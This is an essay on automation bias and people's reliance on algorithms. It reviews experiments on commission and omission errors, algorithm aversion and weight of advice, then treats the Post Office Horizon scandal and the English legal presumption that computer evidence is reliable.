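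Some evidence also suggests that belief in the aid plays a part. Students in the first experiment who followed more wrong instructions were more likely to say that the aid made them more accurate, which was true on average, and that it let them off-load responsibility. In their accountability paper, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed commission errors partly to a failure to take in other information and partly to a belief that automated aids have superior judgement. They attributed omission errors to reduced vigilance alone. So belief may contribute when people follow wrong advice, but it seems to matter little when they miss something the computer didn't report.

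In the reactor scenario, students leaned towards whichever source recommended a shutdown, averaging +0.36 when the computer recommended it and −0.38 when the gauges did. The aids in the cockpit experiments usually recommended an action, while the gauges implied that none was needed. Some of the commission errors, including the engine shutdowns, may therefore reflect a preference for acting when in doubt rather than trust in automation.

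### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the fullest version of the attention explanation. A person with several tasks can't watch everything, so she moves her attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling well. Usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages her to look even less. When the machine eventually fails, she isn't looking at the information that would reveal the failure, or she looks without taking it in. She makes an omission error if the machine was silent and a commission error if it gave a wrong instruction. On this account, complacency and automation bias largely overlap. Parasuraman and Manzey also give belief some role, since a person's attitude to automation affects how much she watches it.

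An experiment published in 1993 by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh supports this explanation. Volunteers missed many of an automated system's failures when they monitored it while doing two other tasks, but caught nearly all of them when monitoring was their only task. A belief that computers are objective should have affected people in both conditions.

The first student experiment fits less well with the idea that the aided students moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. If they had, they should have kept the target lined up better than the unaided students, but there was no significant difference. The aided students also found the flights just as difficult as the unaided students did. The benefit may have been too small to measure, or the aided students may have paid less attention overall.

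People can look at the right instrument and still accept an automated aid's mistake. Manzey and his colleagues recorded which information people opened before they accepted the aid's diagnosis. Some who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened the information that contradicted it.

### Why people monitor badly

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why engineers should expect trouble when people monitor automation. She was writing about industrial plants, where designers automated the work because they thought people were unreliable, then asked a person to make sure the automation was working.

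People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. Citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 research, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

The operator may also be unable to check what the computer is doing. If engineers installed it because it makes better decisions than she does, using more information in less time, she can't work through each decision herself as it happens. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

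Taking over is also hard because manual skill fades without practice and an operator needs time to understand the current state of a plant. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no such preparation. Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because they give operators the least practice.

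Strauch (2017), who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reassessed Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* and concluded that the problems she raised remained unsolved. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) also discusses Bainbridge's paper. It criticises human factors, the study of how people work with machines, for tending to treat variation in human performance as a fault to remove or control. It argues that few of the field's usual solutions would work without that variation, which includes people's ability to adapt.

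Bainbridge's argument explains lapses during a long, dull watch better than it explains Skitka's results. The students had something to respond to about every 40 seconds, and the unaided group watched the same gauges for the same time, so boredom alone can't explain why only the aided students missed so much. But her argument suggests that telling people to watch harder will achieve little, which is roughly what Skitka found with the "Verify" message.

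### How far the results hold

Pressing buttons on a desktop simulator is much simpler than flying. The researchers also planted failures in 12 of every 100 events, far more than a pilot would expect from certified equipment. This may have made the students more suspicious than a pilot would be after years without a fault, in which case the experiment understates the problem. On the other hand, the students had less reason to check because no lives were at risk.

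The pilot experiment was more realistic but small. Nearly every pilot obeyed the false fire message, but the experiment tested only one kind of emergency. It shows little about how the 25 pilots, let alone all pilots, would respond to a false warning about fuel or altitude. The result also seems to conflict with the 2025 survey of AI studies described earlier, which found weaker signs of automation bias among experts doing realistic tasks. Experiments on doctors have found that wrong AI advice can mislead experienced specialists too, so expertise doesn't reliably protect people.

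In the much larger experiment by Beck and colleagues, some participants overlooked mistyped figures even though they had the correct ones in front of them. This supports the general finding that people miss errors they could have caught.

Most of the newer experiments don't directly retest the cockpit findings. Raees and Papangelis found that nearly all the experiments they reviewed used a two-step procedure, in which people must look at the case before they see the advice. The pilots in the simulator, by contrast, could act on the fire message without looking at anything else.

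## Experiments on when people prefer an algorithm's advice and when they reject it

The cockpit experiments did not establish whether people defer to a computer more than to a colleague who gives the same message. Psychologists who study forecasting and advice have tested this directly. In one well-known set of experiments, people abandoned a good algorithm. In another, they gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. To judge either result, we first need to know how much people should rely on algorithms.

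### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In the clinical method, an expert studies the case and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, someone puts the facts of the case into a fixed formula derived from earlier cases. Meehl reviewed 20 studies that had tried both, and in all but one the formulas did about as well as the experts or better.

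*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, which combined 136 studies comparing experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those made by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. They did substantially better in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many of the studies, the two did about equally well, but even then the formula is the better choice if it costs less than an expert's time.

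Formulas do well partly because they give the same answer to the same facts every time, while experts' judgements vary with their mood and with the case they saw before. Extra information doesn't always help experts. In Grove's analysis, they did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person.

Meehl accepted that an expert should override a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema on Friday if she knows he has just broken his leg. But experts make such exceptions too often. In a 1989 review of the evidence, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that when experts were free to depart from a formula, they made more wrong changes than right ones. By the arithmetic given earlier for yes-or-no decisions, these experts would have done better to accept all the formula's predictions without reviewing them.

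### Weight of advice

To measure how far advice moves people, researchers ask for an estimate, show the advice and then ask for a final estimate. They calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears advice of 140, and changes her answer to 120. The advice differed from her guess by 40 and she moved her answer 20 towards it, so the weight she gave the advice is 20/40 = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had kept to 100 and 1 if she had switched to 140.

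When two people are equally good at a task, a weight of 0.5 is usually best, because their errors partly cancel out. If the jar holds 125 sweets, the woman was 25 too low and her adviser 15 too high, but their average is only 5 too low. A better adviser deserves more weight. If the woman's errors are typically twice as large as the adviser's, their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8.

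*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 sets of data covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 37% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description gave no hint of quality, 32% when it suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality.

A low average weight can hide over-trust, since an average of 0.4 could mean that four people in ten copied the advice and the other six ignored it. The measure also doesn't show whether the advice was right. Giving advice a weight of 0.9 is appropriate if the advice is good, but may be a commission error if it is bad.

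### Seeing the algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst and his colleagues wanted to know why people reject formulas that outperform them. In their first study, 361 people played an admissions officer at a business school. They received eight facts, such as test scores and interview quality, about each of a series of real past applicants and predicted how well the applicant had done compared with classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model that predicted the same outcome from the same facts.

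One group began with 15 practice cases in which they saw the model's predictions and the true results. A second group made their own predictions and saw the results, a third saw both sets of predictions, and a control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned a dollar.

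People who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. This pattern held across five studies with 2,367 people in total, and the model was more accurate than the participants in all five. In one study, 354 people chose between the model and another participant rather than themselves. Those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

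Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In their example, a driver who picks a slow route herself shrugs it off, but one whose satnav picks it hesitates to use the satnav again.

In their follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result. The size of the adjustment the researchers allowed hardly mattered. This suggests that people wanted some control more than they wanted to correct particular errors. If so, an institution could make staff more comfortable with a score by adding an override button that does little to correct it.

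Reluctance to use formulas also appears outside the laboratory. The follow-up cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which didn't use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors, although this may be because better-run firms are more likely to use algorithms.

### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, varied only the description of the advice. They asked 202 people to estimate a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds (the person weighed 164). Some read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and the others read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged the estimates.

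Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations, usually considered small to medium in psychology, so the weights in the two groups overlapped a great deal. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when 215 people forecast the chart positions of songs and when 286 people predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. They also asked 199 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

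People gave the advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, but they still relied on it too little. The weight was below 0.5, and a much higher one would have been justified because the advice averaged 415 people's guesses, which cancelled out most of their errors. The label can therefore increase reliance, and here it made people's answers more accurate. We need experiments with bad advice to learn whether it also leads people into error.

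### How both results can hold

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, people in Dietvorst's control groups, who hadn't seen the model make mistakes, chose it more often than they chose a human forecaster. Both papers found that people were fairly willing to rely on an algorithm they knew nothing about. Dietvorst and colleagues didn't claim that people dislike algorithms in general, though later researchers have often cited them as showing this.

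If this explanation is right, over-trust should be worst where users never find out that an output was wrong. A weather forecaster learns by the next morning whether the model was right, but a caseworker who stops a family's benefits because of a mistaken score may never hear about the error and so keep trusting the scores. Seeing errors doesn't always reduce people's trust, though. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Jaap Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err.

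Whether people prefer an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Dietvorst's participants mostly chose between the model's forecasts and their own, while Logg's received advice from either an algorithm or other people. When Logg and colleagues let people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. People tend to favour their own judgement over anyone's advice, so someone who rejects an algorithm's advice might have rejected a colleague's just as readily.

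In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) found that people gave advice from artificial advisers too little weight. At the University of Milano-Bicocca, 89 people watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second and judged the main direction of the dots that moved together. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and could revise their own. Each person worked with seven advisers, which differed in accuracy and expressed confidence. On average the advisers were as accurate as the participants, so the advice deserved a weight of about 0.5. Participants gave it 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second.

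One adviser was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant. People improved a lot with its help, but their final answers were still 6 points less accurate than the adviser's in the first experiment and 4 points less in the second, so they would have done better to copy it every time. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants in advance how accurate they and the adviser were, so ignorance of the difference doesn't explain why they didn't. Overconfidence may be part of the reason. In the first experiment, participants put their chance of being right at 69% on average, but only 46% of their initial answers were right.

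Zonca and colleagues used only artificial advisers, so their results don't show a dislike of machines. The weights participants gave the advice were close to the 30% to 35% that researchers typically find with human advice. Participants gave extra weight to advisers that expressed more confidence on average, even when those advisers were no more accurate. A program that displays "97% certain" may therefore influence users more than its accuracy justifies, whatever they think of computers in general.

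Preferences also depend on which people the algorithm is compared with. Logg's participants compared it with ordinary people like themselves. In earlier studies that Dietvorst and colleagues cite, people gave more weight to human experts than to algorithms, and followed a doctor's recommendation more readily than a computer's. Preferring a doctor to an unfamiliar program may be reasonable. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people divided about equally when asked to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, though many others didn't.

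The evidence is mixed on whether people accept algorithms for objective tasks but reject them for matters of taste, as researchers often say. People have relied more on friends than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes, but Logg's participants preferred the algorithm even for predicting romantic attraction. One possible reason for the difference is that a friend knows your sense of humour, while nobody in Logg's experiment knew the people being judged.

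In Logg's last experiment, national security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Meehl's clinicians had also lost accuracy by trusting their own judgement.

### Experience with AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported a much larger test of reliance, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answer after seeing a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system.

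People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was, how overconfident people were, and whether the researchers described the human or AI adviser as highly competent.

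The researchers couldn't assign people to years of experience with AI, so something else about those with more experience, such as education or interest in technology, might explain the curve. But the curve may help explain why smaller studies disagree. A sample of mostly novices could show aversion, while a sample of casual users could show over-trust.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The military group were less susceptible to automation bias and had better-calibrated views of AI. The paper suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the bias. That is plausible, but the academy selects its students carefully, so the two groups may have differed before any training began. The paper also notes that armed forces could still adopt a flawed system because senior officers decide to, in which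 case even careful operators would be working with a bad tool.

### Teachers and the harsh grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave people plainly wrong advice and varied its stated source. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, each marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, others that an AI system had. For half the teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. For the rest, only one answer was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. Each teacher then gave the grade they thought the work deserved.

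The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3 points.

| Proposed grade | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 points out | 1.59 points out |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points out | 1.81 points out |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected the AI's grade less than a colleague's. The raw difference was 0.20 points (14%). Goulas and colleagues report a difference of 0.30 points (22%) after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. They found no significant difference for lenient grades, but that estimate alone is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A separate test did find that the effect of the AI label depended on whether the grade was too harsh or too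 lenient.

Each answer already had a mark next to it, so these teachers didn't need to hunt for the mistake. The label alone seems to have made some of them hesitate to correct the grade, but the effect is modest. Most of the remaining error was there whichever label they saw, since teachers still left the harsh grade 1.39 points from the fair one when it was labeled as a colleague's.

Deference to the harsh AI grade was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so the pattern is only suggestive. It fits Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people with some familiarity with AI can show more automation bias than people with none.

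### Do people defer because they think machines are objective?

A person can believe a computer is neutral without believing it is correct. For example, she may think a parking-fine system treats everyone alike but often misreads number plates.

There is reasonable evidence that people follow algorithms because they expect them to be accurate. In the meta-analysis of advice, making an adviser sound good rather than poor raised the weight people gave the advice from 32% to 48%. In Logg's photograph experiment, the word "algorithm" raised it from 30% to 45%. The comparison across studies is rough, but it suggests that the label works much like any other sign of a good adviser. If people treated outputs as scripture, as Bogost claims, we would expect far higher weights, and we would expect Dietvorst's participants to have relied more on the model after it erred.

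A belief that computers are perfect could partly explain why people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Someone who expects mistakes from a person but none from a machine will be more shocked when the machine makes the same error. The belief would then lead people to trust the machine too much until they see it err, and to avoid it afterwards. Dietvorst and colleagues list the desire for perfect forecasts among earlier explanations of aversion to algorithms, but their experiments weren't designed to isolate its effect.

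To examine the reasons for the AI label's effect, Goulas and colleagues asked teachers, after grading, to rate the colleague or AI on ability, fairness, responsibility, intent and whether they understood its reasoning. In the harsh case, perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the effect, and perceived responsibility for 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap. Fairness, the closest of the five to neutrality, accounted for no significant part. The teachers' average agreement that AI can grade fairly was also close to the midpoint, at 0.03 on a scale from −5 to +5.

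This is weak evidence about causes, because teachers gave the ratings after grading and may have been justifying their grades. The paper is also inconsistent on its main point. It attributes the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able than a colleague, but reports that they rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's, even in the harsh case. A stronger test would change what people believe about an AI's ability or neutrality before they see its advice, then count how many of its errors they correct.

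Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that describing a task as more objective made people more willing to use an algorithm for it. This is causal evidence that ideas about objectivity affect reliance on algorithms. But the descriptions changed how people saw the task rather than how they saw the algorithm, and someone who thinks a task is mainly a matter of measurement has a good reason to expect an algorithm to do it well.

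Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, secure or impartial than people. S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested the part about security in 2019, with 160 people who booked a flight through an agent that appeared to be either a machine or a human. Participants were more willing to give their credit card details to the machine. The difference came from those who already believed strongly in the rule, as we would expect if that belief caused it. But the experiment didn't test whether people would accept a wrong answer from a machine, and a machine that keeps data safe may still be inaccurate.

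People's belief that algorithms are neutral is clearer when they judge a decision that has already harmed someone. In eight studies, *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues had participants read about a company whose hiring discriminated against women. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had, mainly because they were less likely to think the algorithm was motivated by prejudice.

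The participants were less likely to hold the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. They were right that a program has no grudge against women, and they may well have thought its decisions were wrong. If they made a mistake, it was to let the absence of a motive count in the company's favour, because a rejected applicant loses the same job either way and the company chose to use the program.

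## The Post Office Horizon system and the legal presumption that computers are reliable

Unlike participants in the advice experiments, Britain's subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most of its post offices, could not ignore a computer's answer without serious consequences. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that courts convicted more than 700 branch managers between 1999 and 2015 after a faulty accounting system called Horizon made money appear to be missing. For most of those years, the law of England and Wales presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not.

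### How Horizon could create a shortfall

The Post Office, a state-owned company, began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. The technology company Fujitsu supplied and ran the system. Staff entered every sale, pension payment and cash delivery, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock. If she had less than Horizon's figure, the difference was a shortfall. Her contract made her liable for losses caused by her own carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office demanded the money unless she could show the loss was not her fault.

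A bug found in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015 shows how Horizon could report a shortfall when no money was missing. The subpostmistress took £8,000 in cash to a small outreach branch and scanned the pouch to record its arrival. The screen failed to clear, so she kept pressing enter, and each press recorded another delivery of £8,000. Horizon recorded four deliveries, totalling £32,000. The branch had received only £8,000, so it appeared to be £24,000 short.

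She reported the problem, and Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 duplicate deliveries over about five years. The Post Office or the branches had already corrected nearly all of them. This kind of error was fairly easy to catch because the records of the branch that sent the cash showed only one delivery. When a bug left no second record to compare, a subpostmaster had little evidence beyond her own word that the money had never existed.

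### From a shortfall to prison

Seema Misra took over the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005, and Horizon soon showed shortfalls. She put in her own money and suspected her staff of stealing. Eventually she signed accounts that she knew didn't match the cash in the branch. In January 2008 auditors found £74,609 missing. The Post Office prosecuted her itself, as any person or company in England and Wales may do. It therefore investigated its own alleged loss and decided what evidence to hand over.

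Misra admitted false accounting but denied theft. Her lawyers argued that Horizon might be at fault, and their computer expert asked for more data about it. Judges turned down their applications for wider disclosure. At her trial in October 2010, a Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The jury heard about one old bug, which he said could not explain her losses.

In his summing-up, the judge reminded the jurors that there was no direct evidence that Misra had taken any money. Nobody had found hidden cash or unusual spending. He asked whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was "fundamentally robust and reliable". They convicted her, and he sentenced her to 15 months in prison when she was eight weeks pregnant.

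Days before Misra's trial, the Post Office had received a written report on a different bug, but her lawyers never received it. If a subpostmaster cancelled at a certain point while balancing the accounts, Horizon could drop a discrepancy from the branch's figures but keep it in the Post Office's central records. The bug had hit about 60 branches. Notes of a meeting about it included a warning that it could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data.

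That bug was in a version of Horizon introduced in 2010, so it can't have caused Misra's shortfalls. But the report would have let her lawyers show the jury that Horizon could get a branch's accounts wrong without anyone at the counter noticing.

### Section 69 and its repeal

English law once required more proof. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, quoted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), allowed a computer-produced document into evidence only if the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

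In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Parliament followed this advice in 1999, with effect from 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Courts then relied on a presumption that judges had developed for mechanical instruments such as clocks and traffic lights. The ministry sums up the result as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it is not. A defendant only has to show that the software may have failed, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was working.

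The Law Commission had practical reasons for the change. Computers had become so complex and interconnected that few witnesses could honestly certify that everything behind a printout had worked properly, and someone who had received the printout from another organisation could not certify this at all. Section 69 also missed a common source of error, because a computer can work properly on mistyped figures. The commission quoted the legal scholar Colin Tapper's view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or come from the data entered. The section had also encouraged technical challenges. In one drink-driving case, the breath-testing device's clock was wrong by more than an hour, and the dispute went as far as the House of Lords, which ruled in 1997 that the error didn't matter because the clock had no effect on the alcohol reading.

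Critics mostly attack Tapper's claim. In 2020 the computer scientists Peter Ladkin, Bev Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas argued that large programs always contain faults, many of which show up only in rare circumstances, and that a wrong figure can look like a right one. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* likewise blames the presumption on incorrect conclusions by the Law Commission. The Dalmellington bug supports the critics, since the three false deliveries looked like ordinary entries in the accounts.

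The presumption also obscures the fact that a system that is rarely wrong overall can be wrong in many of the cases that are prosecuted. In an invented example, 10,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and bugs create a large false shortfall in one account in 10,000. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year among 120,000 accounts, so the system is right 99.99% of the time. If 24 subpostmasters a year really do steal, then 12 of the 36 large shortfalls, or a third, are false. A jury that hears only the overall reliability figure will badly underestimate the chance that the defendant is innocent, because the prosecutor chose her case for its shortfall.

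### Why defendants could hardly rebut the presumption

In theory, a subpostmaster had to do little more than raise a real doubt about Horizon, but in practice she needed to know what had gone wrong inside it, and she could see only her own screen and printouts. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its engineers wrote reports on the faults they investigated. If a defendant asked for everything about Horizon's faults, she risked a refusal because the request was too vague, but she couldn't make it more precise without seeing those records.

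Prosecutors in England and Wales have a duty to disclose material that could help the defence, and the presumption that computers are reliable is tolerable only if they do so. The Post Office failed to disclose such material. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that it had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise. Public bodies in Australia and the Netherlands did something similar to people claiming benefits.

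The presumption's own contribution is less clear. Misra's expert had raised doubts about Horizon, and the prosecution called an engineer to answer them, so her jury didn't have to rely on the presumption. The presumption may have done more harm in the many cases that never reached a jury. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft, and a lawyer who saw no way to prove a fault in Horizon had good reason to advise that plea.

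Section 69 did not prevent similar convictions while it was in force. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC* describes the case of Narinder Aujla, who ran a branch in Dudley using Capture, an accounting program that the Post Office used before Horizon. When Capture showed small losses, he covered them with his own money. When the losses grew, the helpline told him to roll them over to the next week, and each time he did, the total increased. In 1996, auditors told him he was £10,000 short. In March 1998, two years before the repeal took effect, he was convicted of five counts of theft and went to prison for four months. The commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent his case to the Court of Appeal.

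Part of the explanation may be that section 69 was easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords held that a store detective who knew how a shop's tills worked could vouch for them, without any expertise in computers. Fujitsu employees also kept using section 69's wording in witness statements for years after its repeal, saying that to the best of their knowledge the system had been working properly. If Parliament had kept the section, the Post Office would probably have satisfied it with the same statements. A right to see the error log would have helped Misra more than a certificate signed by Fujitsu.

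### How the convictions fell

The evidence came out when 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the company agreed to pay them £57.75 million, most of which went on litigation costs. Days later Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had repeatedly caused false shortfalls and that the version in use until 2010 was not remotely robust. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

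In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It ruled that prosecuting these people at all was an affront to justice, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose evidence properly. Courts had quashed only about 100 convictions by early 2024, partly because many of those convicted were too wary of the courts to appeal. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed hundreds more at once in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland passed its own law.

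Even so, the news could take a long time to arrive. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for some 15 years, told the House of Lords about a woman in Northumberland whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998. In February 2026, she received a letter saying her conviction had been overturned, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary debates. The 2024 Act also doesn't cover Capture cases or prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which pursued about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

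A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, covering the harm people suffered and redress. Williams put the number of people prosecuted and convicted at about 1,000, more than the 700 usually given, because he included cases brought by other prosecutors. Families told the inquiry of at least 13 people who had killed themselves. Williams couldn't establish that Horizon was the cause in every case, but he considered it a real possibility.

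Most victims never went to court. They repaid money they didn't owe, and some lost their businesses or homes. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants and settled 87% of the Horizon claims it had received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Fujitsu has acknowledged a moral duty to contribute. MPs complained that the company had still not said how much it would pay or when, according to LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

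### Misplaced trust or concealment

Williams found that some senior and less senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Yet the company "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate. Employees who denied errors they knew about were concealing them, but those who only should have known may have trusted the system too much.

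The evidence of concealment is strongest from 2010 onwards, beginning with the bug report that Misra's lawyers never saw. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Fujitsu's main expert witness had not told courts about bugs he knew of. The next month Clarke wrote that, as he understood it, someone had given an instruction to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults. People already convicted in Post Office prosecutions learned of his advice only in 2020. In 2015 the company dismissed Second Sight, the independent investigators it had hired to examine Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the company later spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the subpostmasters' civil case.

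Some executives may have avoided finding out the truth about Horizon. In January 2015 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, was preparing to face a committee of MPs and asked colleagues whether anyone could access the system remotely. She asked for "the true answer", but also wrote that she needed to say it was not possible. She wanted that answer because another would have been very damaging, and it is hard to attribute that to reverence for computers.

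The Post Office also had money at stake. Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026) argues that the Post Office took in millions of pounds in repaid shortfalls and noted the profit instead of asking why the figures didn't add up. Freeths is the law firm that represented the 555 claimants, so it is hardly neutral, but the Post Office did have a financial incentive not to look for bugs, because finding them could have meant owing that money back.

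It is harder to tell what the company's lawyers believed. After Misra's conviction, one of them wrote that he hoped it would dissuade other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". He may have thought the complaints were excuses, or he may only have wanted them to stop. Police are now investigating what individuals knew. Rowe reports that they are focusing on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 of them under caution. They are still preparing files for prosecutors, who will decide on charges.

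Judges had no stake in Horizon, so their decisions are better evidence of trust. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington who couldn't afford a lawyer, and in January 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon had worked properly in all material respects. Beamish told the Lords about June Tooby, who defended herself in a case about Capture. He said she told the judge why she thought the computer was wrong, and the judge dismissed the idea out of hand. These judges may have thought that computers rarely err. They may also have doubted an unrepresented person who was accused of owing money and blamed someone else, as they would have if the records had been in a paper ledger.

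Nobody knows what the juries thought, because English law forbids jurors to reveal their deliberations. Misra's jurors heard an engineer vouch for Horizon in person, so they may have trusted him more than the machine. They had another reason to doubt her, since she had admitted signing false accounts. To an outsider this looked like something a thief would do, but Horizon's errors had forced her to either sign or stop trading.

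Many subpostmasters trusted Horizon at first as well. Misra suspected her staff, and Aujla searched his own books for a mistake. Several said helpline staff told them that nobody else was having problems. A subpostmaster who believed this had good reason to blame herself, because a fault in a program used by thousands of branches should have affected others too.

Concealment therefore explains more of the scandal, especially how long it lasted, than people's trust in Horizon as objective does. But that trust made concealment much easier. If judges had treated Horizon's figures as one side's claim in a dispute about money, they would have been more willing to order the Post Office to hand over its error records.

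### Reform since 2025

The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. The ministry proposed that any change should apply only to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs, and not to evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The distinction is sensible, but the ministry also excluded breathalyser readouts from the change. A breathalyser calculates an alcohol level from a physical measurement, so software generates its readout in much the same sense as it generates a Horizon branch balance. The better reasons for the exclusion are practical: courts handle many drink-driving cases, and the devices have to pass official tests before the police may use them.

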